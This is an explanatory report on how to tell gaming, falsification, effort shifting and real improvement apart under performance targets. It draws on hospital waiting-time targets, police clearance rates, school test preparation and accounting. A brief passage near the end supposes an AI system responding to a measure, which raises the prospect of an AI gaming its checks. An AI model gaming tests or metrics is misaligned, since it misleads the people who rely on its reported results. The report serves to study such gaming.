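# Distinguishing gaming, fabrication and genuine improvement under performance metrics

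## What a performance measure is and why a rise in it is ambiguous

A performance measure is a number used to judge how well a person, an organisation or an AI system is doing. Examples include the share of emergency patients a hospital treats within four hours, a school's average test score, the proportion of reported crimes a police force solves, and the number of automated checks an AI system's code passes. The same rise in such a number can occur because the work got better, because people moved their effort to whatever the number covers, because they found a favourable way of counting, or because they wrote down something false.

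A *target* is a level of the measure to which someone in authority attaches a reward or a punishment, and the *stakes* are what a person or organisation stands to gain or lose by it. The stakes were high for English hospitals in the early 2000s. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how every National Health Service trust (a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) received a published annual rating from zero to three stars. A trust that failed a few key targets risked a zero rating, and its chief executive risked dismissal. From March 2003, the key target for emergency departments was to see 90% of patients within four hours, and this rose to 98% from January 2005.

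The *domain* of a measure is everything its users want it to stand for, most of which it does not record. The four-hour figure measures only time, but its domain also includes correct diagnosis, pain relief and safe discharge. A minister who reads "95%" and concludes that emergency care is in good shape is drawing a conclusion about the whole domain from the small part that the figure records.

### The forty-word vocabulary test

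The education researcher Daniel Koretz uses a thought experiment in *Measuring Up* (2008) to show how this inference works and how it fails. A magazine publisher wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. The typical adolescent knows far too many words to test, so the publisher picks 40. Almost nobody knows *vilipend* and almost everybody knows *carpet*, so the publisher needs words such as *feckless*, which some applicants know and others don't. Swapping *feckless* for an equally hard word would move a few individuals up or down, which is ordinary measurement error, but the average over many applicants would stay the same. If the words are well chosen, the 40 answers give a reasonable estimate of who has the larger vocabulary.

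Koretz then imagines stopping every applicant on the way to the test and teaching them the 40 words. Most applicants now score high. Those who listened to the lesson outscore those who did not, even if their vocabularies are smaller, so a publisher who hires by score will hire the wrong people.

Suppose there are 20,000 words of suitable difficulty and an applicant knows half of them. Without the lesson, the applicant should get about 20 of the 40 right, and the publisher would correctly estimate a vocabulary of 10,000 words. After the lesson, the applicant gets all 40 right and the estimate doubles to 20,000, although the applicant's real vocabulary has grown only from 10,000 to 10,020.

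The test in this story is sound, and its score accurately shows that the applicant knows the 40 words. The error lies in inferring from those 40 how many of the other 19,960 the applicant knows. Choosing 40 better words would not help if the applicants got a lesson in those too. For this reason Koretz holds that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a test and never to the test itself. He calls the failure *score inflation*, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in mastery of the domain. A rise can be half inflation and half learning. Inflation also requires no dishonesty, since the person giving the lesson may sincerely think of it as teaching. Koretz sorts the ways of preparing students for a test into seven types, ranging from more effective teaching to plain cheating.

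*Real improvement* is a rise in the measure matched by better performance across the domain. An applicant who spent a year reading widely might gain only five points on the test, but would also know more of the words that are not on it.

### Campbell's two claims

Koretz's story doesn't explain why anyone would intercept the applicants. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating government programmes, had argued more generally three decades earlier that people interfere with a number because others use it to make decisions. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used for a society's decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers usually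 call this Campbell's law, but Campbell himself spoke of two laws, and it is useful to distinguish them.

Pressure to improve a performance figure can do two kinds of harm. The figure may stop tracking what it used to track, which misleads whoever reads it. The teaching, policing or nursing it measures may also get worse, which harms pupils, suspects or patients who may never see the figure.

Both claims are about how a measure is used. Campbell compared voting statistics with census data in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in the vote and very few in the census, yet people in the region distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Safeguards can't explain the difference, since the voting figures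 had more of them.

Campbell's police example shows both kinds of corruption. Some American police departments were judged by their *clearance rate*, the proportion of crimes solved, and faced pressure from administrators and the public when it was low. Drawing on a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described officers who failed to record complaints or delayed recording them until they had solved them. Suppose citizens make 100 complaints and the police solve 20, a clearance rate of 20%. If officers never record 50 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises to 20 out of 50, or 40%, although the police have solved no more crimes. This mainly damages the indicator. Campbell added that such evasions are hard to check because no independent record of the complaints exists.

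The other response used plea bargaining, in which a prisoner agrees to plead guilty in exchange for a lighter punishment. A burglar caught in the act could get a shorter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries. Ten such confessions would raise the share of burglaries counted as solved by the invented force above from 40% to 60%. Both sides gained from the deal, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Such deals damage sentencing and police work as well as the measure, because punishment falls as the list of admitted crimes grows, and the police have less reason to look for whoever really committed the ten burglaries.

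Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", and Skolnick's view of the false confessions was a judgment not based on a count. The incentive also existed outside American plea bargaining. In England and Wales, police forces could count a burglary as cleared up when a convicted prisoner admitted to it during a "prison visit". New counting rules ended the practice on 1 April 1999, according to a Home Office answer in Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament. Some of those admissions were presumably true, but the new rules removed the statistical reward for collecting any of them.

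Fifty years later, the same problem arose in Washington, D.C. In December 2025 the mayor asked the city's inspector general to look into allegations that police had been recording serious crimes as lesser ones. *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) found that the department had disbanded its independent unit for checking crime classifications around 2013 and never replaced it, leaving district commanders and their supervisors to catch errors. This is risky, according to research the inspectors cited, because people who record crime and are judged by the recorded totals have an incentive to influence them. The inspectors also recommended that a new review unit compare incident reports with the log of calls for service, which would come close to the independent record that Campbell found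 missing. The department agreed to restore independent review but declined to include the call data.

The inspectors did not set out to establish whether past figures were right, and the other evidence is mixed. The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority alleged in *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025) that the then police chief had pressed commanders to put lowering reported crime ahead of lowering crime itself. The former chief denies manipulating statistics. The news outlet NOTUS reported in *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* that 13 senior officials face proposed dismissal after an internal investigation, and that homicides, perhaps the hardest crime to hide, have fallen every year since 2023. Crime can fall while some commanders also understate it, and the published total alone would not show how much of the reported fall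 is due to each.

The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about British monetary policy, now known as Goodhart's law. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control (quoted in Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

### Four outcomes behind one reported success

Campbell's claims say that something may go wrong as pressure grows. They do not help a reader who has a favourable figure in hand and wants to know whether anything did. Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, put that reader's problem in its sharpest form. When an English hospital trust reported that it had met its targets, Bevan and Hood argued, neither the government nor the public could tell which of four situations lay behind the report:

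1. All is well, in the work that the targets cover and in the work that they leave out.
2. The measured work is as good as reported, but the trust achieved this by letting unmeasured work fall to an unacceptable level.
3. The figures look fine, but what staff did to obtain them ran against the reason for having the target. The usual phrase is "hitting the target and missing the point".
4. The trust missed the target and hid the failure, through ambiguous reporting or outright fabrication.

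All three bad outcomes have occurred in practice. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients are thought to have lost their vision over two years as a result. The recorded waiting times for new patients could still have been accurate. This is Campbell's corruption of the process without corruption of the indicator, and it shows why the two claims need separating. Elsewhere, a target meant to make family doctors easier to see required practices to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices responded by refusing to book any further ahead than that, and in one survey 30% of patients said their practice would not book three or more working days in advance.

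Bevan and Hood illustrate concealed failure with a 2001 finding by the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending. Nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The adjustments ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to what looked like deliberate misstatement.

The government could not tell these situations apart for three reasons. First, its targets covered only part of what it cared about. Bevan and Hood divide a government's concerns into those with good measures, such as waiting times; those with imperfect measures, such as death rates, which can start an inquiry but cannot settle it; and those with no usable data, which include much of the clinical quality of care. Judging a trust by its targets treats the measured part as if it represented the whole. Second, some managers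 will volunteer their failures and others will exploit any loophole, and the government does not know how many it has of each. Third, much of the data came from the same trusts whose ratings depended on it, and nobody audited it systematically.

The argument holds only for someone who has nothing but the reported figure, to whom the four outcomes look alike. The paper could cite Bristol and the altered waiting lists because inquiries and auditors had uncovered them. The Audit Commission, another public auditor, spot-checked data quality at 55 trusts and concluded that the errors it found did not undermine the national trends, which is evidence against large-scale fabrication. This finding has little bearing on the cancelled eye appointments or the closed booking lines, because a check for accuracy would not detect a harmful practice that was accurately recorded.

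Bevan and Hood apply the word "gaming" to almost every subversive response to a target, from neglecting unmeasured work to manipulating data. Narrower terms make it easier to say what went wrong. *Effort shifting* is moving time or resources from unmeasured work to measured work, within the rules. *Gaming* is raising the measure by exploiting how its rules define, time or count things, against the measure's purpose but without creating a false record. *Falsification* is making the record show something that did not happen, and *fabrication* is the extreme case, inventing the data outright. Concealed failure, as Bevan and Hood describe it, could be either gaming or falsification, because a trust may have read an ambiguous definition in its own favour or may have lied.

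### An invented emergency department

A single organisation can game a measure, fabricate data and genuinely improve in the same month. An imaginary emergency department sees 1,000 patients a month. It used to report treating 770 of them within four hours, and it now reports 950. These proportions are close to the real ones for England. Bevan and Hood cite official findings that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments in 2002 and 5.3% did in the spring of 2004. The breakdown of the 180 extra patients is invented.

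| Extra patients | What happened | Did they get treatment sooner? | Is the record true? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | The department treated them faster, at no cost to other work | Yes | Yes | Real improvement |
| 40 | Staff taken from follow-up clinics treated them faster | Yes, while clinic patients lost out | Yes | Effort shifting |
| 35 | They waited in ambulances outside before the clock started | No | Yes, by the rule that starts the clock at the door | Gaming |
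| 25 | Someone altered their recorded times | No | No | Falsification |

According to Bevan and Hood, doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Inspectors found patients waiting in ambulances until a hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. The inspectors also found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under a separate eight-minute limit.

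The department's gain was only partly real, because 120 of the 180 patients did get treatment sooner but the rest did not. Moreover, 40 patients were treated faster to the detriment of the follow-up clinics. Whether their faster care counts as an improvement depends on what the clinic patients lost, and on whether the domain of the measure is emergency care or the hospital as a whole.

None of this is visible from outside. The outsider has two published figures and can subtract one from the other:

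real improvement + effort shifting + gaming + falsification = 180

That is one equation with four unknowns. Just over a million combinations of non-negative whole numbers satisfy it, including one in which the whole gain of 180 is real improvement and one in which it is all altered records. More monthly figures do not narrow the range, because each adds one equation and four unknowns. Some terms may also be negative. If care had slowed down, so that 20 fewer patients than before really received treatment in time, 200 false records would still produce a reported gain of 180.

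No fixed discount, such as a third off every reported gain, will correct for misreporting if the error can run in either direction. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) shows how this can happen with crime statistics. In its model, an offender may commit a crime, and an enforcer chooses both how hard to work and what to report, taking into account what the report will lead others to believe. When a policy changes, its effect on reported crime can overstate or understate its effect on true crime. Making data harder to manipulate can even increase misreporting. The model shows what may happen, but not how large the error is in any actual police force.

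People inside the hospital can work out the breakdown much more easily because they have information that the published monthly figure leaves out. The clinic's appointment book would show which sessions lost their staff, the ambulance crews know how long they waited outside, and the computer system may have kept the original times.

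## How the main taxonomies divide responses to a measure

Researchers in education, public administration and accounting have each drawn up categories for separating the parts of a reported gain, suited to the problems of their own field. The categories overlap, but they rely on different tests, such as whether a gain carries over to other exams, what pattern it leaves in the figures, what caused it, or whether producing it broke a rule. The same word can therefore mean different things in different taxonomies. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" broadly, for example, but in another taxonomy it means only one kind of slacking.

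### Whether a gain carries over

Koretz sorts seven ways of preparing pupils for a test by whether the gains would also appear on other tests and outside school. Gains from working more effectively, teaching more and working harder normally would. These methods include improving the curriculum and adding hours of teaching, but all of them have limits. Some schools have taken away young children's recess to raise scores, which Koretz considers undesirable whether or not it works, and too heavy a workload can put pupils off learning. Cheating is at the other extreme and is simply bad.

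The remaining types can produce real learning, inflated scores or a mixture. *Reallocation* moves classroom time, homework or other resources towards the content of a particular test. Administrators also reallocate resources when they assign their best teachers to the grades that take the important tests. *Alignment* means matching both the test and the teaching to published standards. *Coaching* concentrates on small details of the test, many of which have little to do with the subject.

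Reallocation inflates a score but leaves it accurate for the material on the test, as with Koretz's 40 words, whereas coaching can make the score misleading even about that material. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the value of *x* in 3*x* + 7 = 22 and offers 3, 5 and 8. A pupil coached to try each number can find that only 5 works and get the mark without knowing how to solve an equation. Asking the same question without the three options would expose the coaching, but reallocation shows up only in questions on the topics that lost teaching time.

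A little coaching can also make a score more accurate. Young children who have never seen a machine-scored answer sheet may know the answers but fill in the wrong bubbles. A short lesson on how to fill in the sheet raises their scores without teaching them any mathematics, and the higher scores better reflect what they know.

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, had earlier classified test preparation by its likely effect on the validity of gains. They argued that traditional ways of validating a test were inadequate for gains made under high stakes. Under this classification, a school visitor who sees a teacher spend an extra week on algebra can identify reallocation, but cannot judge whether it is good or bad without knowing what the pupils missed that week.

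### Patterns from Soviet planning

Bevan and Hood take three types of gaming from studies of the Soviet economy, where for about 60 years central planners set production targets for state enterprises.

A *ratchet effect* arises when planners base next year's target on this year's output, which gives a manager who expects to stay in the job a reason to limit output. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A *threshold effect* arises when all that counts is reaching a set level. Those below the level have a reason to improve, while those above it can do somewhat worse and still meet it, so performance clusters around the target.

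*Output distortion* is meeting a target while sacrificing important aspects of performance that nobody measures. Campbell gives the example of a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the total weight of its products, it made only its largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of items, it made only its smallest. The production figures could be accurate in both cases even though customers went without the nails they needed.

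Bevan and Hood later use "output distortion" in a second sense. When discussing evidence from English hospitals and ambulance services, they describe gaming through "distortion of reported output", and their leading example is the "corrected" ambulance response times. Unlike the nail factory, which distorted what it made, the ambulance services distorted what they reported. The same heading covers cancelling operations, which is effort shifting, and keeping patients waiting in ambulances, which is gaming in the narrow sense. This report uses "output distortion" in its original sense, the neglect of important work that the target leaves out.

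Several kinds of behaviour can produce the same ratchet or threshold pattern. Ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and Bevan and Hood found that services aimed to meet this target without exceeding it. There were strong allegations that some met it by moving their depots from the countryside to the towns, where a crew can reach more patients quickly. Others may have improved their dispatching, and some altered their recorded response times. Any of these could produce a cluster of services near 75%.

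### Causes, consequences and rules

*On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (Smith, 1995) lists eight side effects and groups them by cause. The causes include a mismatch between an organisation's objectives and what the scheme measures, the difficulty of measuring some things, and the limited ability of those in charge to interpret the data. This grouping is useful for repairing a scheme, because different causes call for different repairs.

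Several of the eight concern what managers focus on. *Tunnel vision* is focusing on the parts of performance that a scheme quantifies and neglecting the rest, and *myopia* is focusing on the short term. *Suboptimisation* is pursuing narrow local objectives to the detriment of the whole organisation. In Smith's example, managers of British benefit offices resisted a new computer system because retraining staff threatened their targets for settling claims quickly. *Measure fixation* is pursuing the measure instead of the objective behind it.

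Smith divides *misrepresentation* into creative reporting, which is possible when staff have some discretion over how to record an event, and fraud. *Misinterpretation* is a mistake by whoever reads the figures, which can happen even when the figures are sound. *Ossification* is paralysis that results when indicators discourage innovation. Smith uses "gaming", the eighth item, only for the ratchet effect. A school that cuts its costs this year may face a tougher cost target next year, so its managers have a reason to avoid making savings and blame their circumstances.

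Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, cite a survey of 104 British primary school head teachers, whose comments touched on every item in the list except ossification. These comments show that heads recognised the problems, but not how often each occurred.

Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, look for the motive behind what they call organisational cheating. Public agencies exist to produce outcomes such as a protected environment, but an agency's contribution to an outcome is hard to measure. Governments therefore tend to judge agencies by outputs they can count, such as inspections. Goal displacement occurs when an agency pursues the output instead of the outcome.

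Radnor, in *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?* (2008), sorts types of organisational gaming into a two-by-two grid, by whether the gaming occurs at a low or a high level and whether its extent is internal or external. The grid is meant to identify the kinds with the most dangerous consequences. Severity is separate from honesty, though, since a lawful reinterpretation of a national target may harm thousands of patients while a clerk's false entry may harm nobody. Radnor acknowledges that some cases may not fit into one box.

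Accountants can use accounting rules to separate earnings management from fraud. Dechow and Skinner (2000), in *Earnings management*, compared the views of academics with those of regulators and practitioners, who tended to see the practice as widespread and urgent. According to Sack's reference entry, *Earnings Management*, Dechow and Skinner drew a fine distinction between aggressive accounting and fraud. Managers intend to distort the picture of their company's earnings in both, but fraud violates generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the American rules for company accounts, while earnings management stays within them.

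Managers can raise reported profit in many ways while staying within GAAP. A company can lower its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, which changes only the accounts. It can also cut its research budget, which changes the business. The accounts record the lower spending correctly, but the company may have fewer products to sell in five years.

### Three questions and four categories

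These schemes serve different purposes, and none of them sorts by everything that the reader of a reported gain needs to know. Three questions cover most of it:

1. Did performance improve across the domain?
2. Did the method respect the purpose of the rule?
3. Is the record true?

Koretz's scheme mainly concerns the first question. Measure fixation and "hitting the target and missing the point" concern the second, and the distinction between creative reporting and fraud is close to the third. Some formal work makes only one distinction, between manipulation and improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) does this in a model of how people respond to a firm's acceptance threshold.

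Taken together, the answers produce the four categories in use here.

| Category | Did the domain improve? | Did the method respect the rule's purpose? | Is the record true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effort shifting | The measured part did, while other parts lost time or resources | Yes, for the measured part | Yes |
| Gaming | No | No | Yes, as the rules define the terms |
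| Falsification | No | No | No |

The questions apply separately to each part of a gain, and it makes sense to check first whether the record is true. If a patient's recorded waiting time is false, it is no evidence of faster treatment, and there is nothing further to classify. If it is true, the next question is whether the patient was treated sooner or only counted differently. The question of who else lost as a result arises only if the patient was treated sooner.

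The next table places the types from each scheme in these categories.

| Scheme | Type | Usual category | Where it can also fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koretz | Working more effectively, teaching more, working harder | Real improvement | Effort shifting, if the extra hours come out of other subjects |
| Koretz | Reallocation, alignment | Effort shifting | Real improvement, if the neglected material matters little |
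| Koretz | Coaching | Gaming | None of the four, if it only clears up confusion about the answer sheet |
| Koretz | Cheating | Falsification, if an adult changes the answers | Gaming, if pupils learn the actual questions in advance |
| Bevan and Hood | Output distortion as neglect of unmeasured work | Effort shifting | Gaming, if the measured work also misses the point |
| Bevan and Hood | Output distortion as distorted reporting | Falsification | Gaming, if the rules allow the entry |
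| Bevan and Hood | Threshold effect | Any of the four | It is a pattern with several possible causes |
| Bevan and Hood; "gaming" in Smith | Ratchet effect | Gaming, over more than one year | It lowers the present figure |
| Smith | Tunnel vision, myopia, suboptimisation | Effort shifting | Gaming, if the measured gain is itself empty |
| Smith | Measure fixation | Gaming | Effort shifting, if the measured work really improves |
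| Smith | Creative reporting | Gaming | Falsification, if no reading of the rules supports the entry |
| Smith | Fraud | Falsification | None |
| Smith | Misinterpretation, ossification | None of the four | One is a reader's error, the other a failure to change |
| Bohte and Meier | Goal displacement | Effort shifting | Gaming or falsification, when it leads to cheating |
| Radnor | Gaming by level and extent | Gaming | Any kind of manipulation, since the grid sorts by reach |
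| Dechow and Skinner | Earnings management | Gaming | Effort shifting, if the company cuts useful spending |
| Dechow and Skinner | Fraudulent accounting | Falsification | None |

The ratchet effect is hard to group with other kinds of gaming because they raise a figure, while a manager who holds back keeps it down. The manager benefits later, when an easy target makes ordinary work look successful. An outsider who examines only one year would miss this kind of gaming.

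Whether a response counts as gaming or falsification can depend on a definition. English hospitals had a target of finding a bed within 12 hours for patients admitted as emergencies, so that they would not spend the night on a trolley. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. This was gaming if the rules did not define a bed, but falsification if they required a bed to be on a ward. The patient spent the night in a corridor in both cases, so only the rules could show which category applied.

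A figure can also change without anyone responding to the measure. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how the percentage of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell while the police arrested more offenders and the courts penalised more of them. Crime had become more violent, which the indicator did not account for. The police were also arresting more people in groups for a single offence, such as vandalism, so each arrest accounted for fewer crimes. The four categories describe how people respond to a measure, so they apply only after the figure has been adjusted for changes in the mix of cases.

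### Texarkana and the meaning of the goal

The first question assumes that everyone agrees on the domain. In an American experiment Campbell describes, one side claimed the domain was the test itself.

Schools in Texarkana hired private contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to specific questions from the final test. The contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to improve scores on that one test. Their argument drew on operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing more than the procedure that measures it. On this view, a higher score is educational progress by definition.

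The argument would hold for some tests. Koretz mentions a teacher who wants to know whether a class has learned last week's vocabulary list. The teacher draws no conclusions about other words and is delighted if most pupils get most of the list right. Here the test covers the whole domain, and the teacher is supposed to teach the words on it beforehand.

It fails in Texarkana because the schools were paying for education and used the score as evidence that they were getting it. If they had wanted only the score, they could have handed out the answers themselves and not bought the machines. How people use a measure has to determine its domain, and the party whose pay depends on the measure cannot narrow that domain afterwards to fit the result. A badly written contract might still have obliged the schools to pay, but that obligation would not show what the children had learned.

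By the three questions, the Texarkana gains were gaming, because the pupils really did give the recorded answers, but their wider knowledge had not improved to match and the method defeated the purpose of the test. The gains would have been falsification if the contractors had also certified that nobody had seen the questions. Most observers found the episode scandalous, and the fact that "gaming" sounds milder than "falsification" is no reason to disagree with them.

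Practice on *similar* questions is harder to classify, and Campbell noted that people were still debating it. Suppose the final test asks for 15% of 80. A teacher can tell the pupils that the answer is 12, drill them in finding 15% of 60 and 15% of 40, or teach them what a percentage is. The pupils who memorised "12" have learned nothing else. Those who had the drill may be able to find 15% of any number but still be unable to say what percentage 12 is of 80. Some pupils will generalise from the drill and others will not, so the practice can't be classified only by how closely it resembles the test. Pupils' answers to a differently worded question would show which of them had generalised.

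A gain also depends on the first score. Campbell mentions rumours that other programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, to make the later gain look larger. Others were said to teach only the children with the lowest first scores. Some of those children had just had a bad day and would have scored higher the second time without extra teaching, an effect called regression to the mean. In such a programme, both scores can be accurate while the difference between them is weak evidence of the teaching's effect.

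### Is alignment an improvement?

Alignment, unlike what the Texarkana contractors did, has many defenders, and it has become official policy in much of American education. Supporters argue that a state should first publish what pupils ought to learn, then build a test from those standards and expect schools to teach them. In their view, teaching to such a test means teaching the curriculum, and a higher score is what the state asked for. Many people in education also believe alignment protects against score inflation.

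Koretz rejects this, calling alignment "just reallocation by another name". A test built from standards still covers only a small sample of them, so teachers who concentrate on what the test usually contains will neglect the rest. The result depends on how important the neglected material is.

In a hypothetical state, the mathematics standards cover ten equally important topics, and the test regularly draws on six of them. Pupils begin with 60% mastery of every topic. Teachers then move time from the four rarely tested topics to the other six. Mastery of the six rises to 70%, and mastery of the four falls to 50%. The reported score rises by ten points, but average mastery of all ten topics rises by only two, to 62%. If mastery of the four had fallen to 45%, the average would have stayed at 60%, and the whole reported gain would have been inflation.

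Supporters of alignment are right that some reallocation is desirable, and Koretz agrees. If a test shows that ninth-grade pupils are weak at basic algebra, their teachers should spend more time on it. Koretz disputes the claim that alignment prevents inflation, and he has the better argument. Matching a test to the standards ensures that everything on the test is in the standards, but protecting the four neglected topics would require everything in the standards to be on the test, which matching does not ensure.

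Teachers can truthfully call their lessons "aligned" whether they follow the published standards or past papers. A teacher who follows the standards teaches all ten topics, including the four that will probably not be tested, while one who studies past papers teaches only six. Only the first approach gives any protection against score inflation.

A state could also decide that the four topics no longer matter and remove them from its standards. The domain would then consist of six topics, and the ten-point gain would be real. Test scores cannot show whether pupils are better off without the other four, because that depends on what schools are for.

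### Whether gaming requires intent

People usually understand gaming as deliberate, and Bevan and Hood build this into their theory by dividing the providers of a public service into four kinds according to motive. "Saints" report their own failures, as St George's hospital in London did in 2000 when it drew attention to two runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor disguise them. The Bristol Royal Infirmary, for example, made no attempt in the 1990s to hide very high death rates in its heart surgery on children. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but exploit the targets when they have the reason and the opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor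 who killed at least 215 patients.

Bevan and Hood attribute gaming only to reactive gamers and rational maniacs. But their broad definition of gaming also covers neglecting unmeasured work, which an honest trier can do without noticing. For example, a ward manager sincerely trying to reduce waiting times may never see the follow-up patients who wait longer as a result.

How broadly gaming is defined also affects estimates of how common it is. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations practising reactive gaming at between 7% and 33% in the studies they cite. The lower figure is the three of 41 hospital trusts where auditors found evidence of deliberately misreported waiting lists, and the upper is the third of ambulance trusts with "corrected" response times. By the three questions, most of this looks like falsification, so the range is of little use for estimating how many organisations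 bent the rules without creating a false record.

Van Thiel and Leeuw define a performance paradox as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. They classify these paradoxes mainly by intent, separating those that arise unintentionally from those that organisations create on purpose. Their own example shows how hard the two are to keep apart. Employment offices are supposed to help the people who most need it, but their funders judge them by how many clients find work, so staff favour clients who would find work easily. Van Thiel and Leeuw present this first as an unintended result of the indicator and then use it to illustrate *cream skimming*, a deliberate strategy of serving the easiest cases, although the clients and the placement figures would be the same in both versions.

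People can also mislead others in good faith. Van Thiel and Leeuw include American teachers who helped pupils cheat on tests among the unintended cases, and remark that most educators would call this extra help for a failing student. The teacher's sincerity doesn't make the score a better guide to what the student knows.

Accounting researchers face the same difficulty. Becker (2003), summarizing a paper by Dechow and Skinner, notes that definitions of earnings management rest on what managers intended, which nobody can measure. The paper's example is a software company that sells a program together with future customer support. The company reports part of the price as income only later, as it provides the support, which makes its earnings smoother than its cash receipts. Under a definition based on intent, two such companies with identical accounts could be classified differently because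 only one company's managers also hoped to meet a profit forecast.

The three-question test avoids this result because it depends on the purpose of the rule rather than the intent of the person. The rule on unearned income exists to match income with the work that earns it. The software company's entries do that, so they are not gaming, whatever its managers intended. Keeping patients in ambulances defeats the purpose of a waiting-time target, even if the staff believe they are only following procedure. An outsider can therefore classify two identical acts the same way without knowing anyone's intentions, which is especially important when an AI system is responding to the measure.

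If the definition of gaming leaves out intent, calling something gaming no longer implies that anyone deserves blame, so a decision to punish needs a separate inquiry. The law already requires such an inquiry for fraud, which according to Sack requires proof of an intent to injure. False records also need an inquiry into intent before anyone is blamed, because some are errors, such as a clerk mistyping a time. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of entries, but errors from a mistaken procedure that always shortens the recorded wait do not, and they mislead readers as badly as a lie would.

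Intent still matters when a record contains estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million, and a manager privately expects 5% of it never to arrive but enters 2%, which the auditors accept as reasonable. Reported profit is then $300,000 higher than it would be under the manager's private estimate. The entry is meant to record a judgement about the future, so whether it is honest depends on what the manager believed. Even if the losses turn out to be 5%, an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate was dishonest or unlucky, although estimates that err in the company's favour every year are grounds for suspicion.

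Motive also helps predict what people will do after a loophole is closed. An honest trier who learns that a practice defeats the purpose of a target will probably stop, while a reactive gamer is more likely to look for another loophole. People also move between groups. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, because those who report honestly see others do better by gaming, and some start gaming too.

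## Real improvement and the second measure that confirms it

An outsider usually cannot watch the work to see which of the four categories a gain belongs to, but can look for signs of real improvement beyond the reported figure. If a school's pupils have become better at mathematics, they should score higher on a mathematics test that nobody prepared them for. There should be a change in the school that could have caused the gain, such as longer lessons or a better textbook. And the gain should not have come at the expense of other things that matter, such as science.

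These checks catch different problems. Altering answer sheets raises scores on one test but not on the other. Moving teaching hours from science to mathematics may raise scores on both mathematics tests, and the loss appears only in science. A visible cause is the weakest evidence of the three, because coaching pupils for a test also involves visible effort.

### How to use a second measure

A *second measure* is an independent measure of the same domain that carries no stakes. Using one takes four steps:

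1. Find a measure that covers the same domain. If it covers different material, pupils may have learned what the first test covers and still show no gain on the second.
2. Check that nobody who can influence the result gains from raising it.
3. Keep the questions unpredictable in content and format, so that preparing for the first test does not also prepare pupils for the second.
4. Give both tests before and after the period in question, to comparable groups, and convert each gain into standard deviations (SD).

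The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely individual scores spread around the average, and dividing gains by it makes them comparable across tests with different scales. Suppose the average on a state's own test rises from 500 to 520, with an SD of 40, and the average on a second test rises from 240 to 243, with an SD of 30. The gains are 20/40 = 0.5 SD and 3/30 = 0.1 SD. The second test confirms a gain of 0.1 SD. The other 0.4 SD may be score inflation, but some of it may be real learning of material that only the state test covers.

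Pass rates are a poor way to compare progress on two tests, because the tests can record the same gain in scores and still appear to disagree. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD lifts the pass rate from 50% to 54% when the pass mark is at the average, but only from 93.3% to 94.5% when the pass mark is 1.5 SD below it. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that many such comparisons mix up the trend with the choice of cut-off or score scale, and propose a method that depends on neither.

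### Teacher bonuses in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports one of the best-documented cases of a rewarded gain that looks real. The study was a randomised trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's improvement, and the last 100 had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a teacher's annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 SD higher in mathematics and 0.17 SD higher in language than pupils in the schools without bonuses.

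The researchers had made the tests hard to manipulate. Outside teams gave the tests, checked each pupil's identity and marked the papers at a supervised central location. In the first year, a child who took the opening test but missed the final one counted as having made no progress, so that teachers would have less reason to keep weak pupils at home. Two cases of cheating came to light in the second year, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis.

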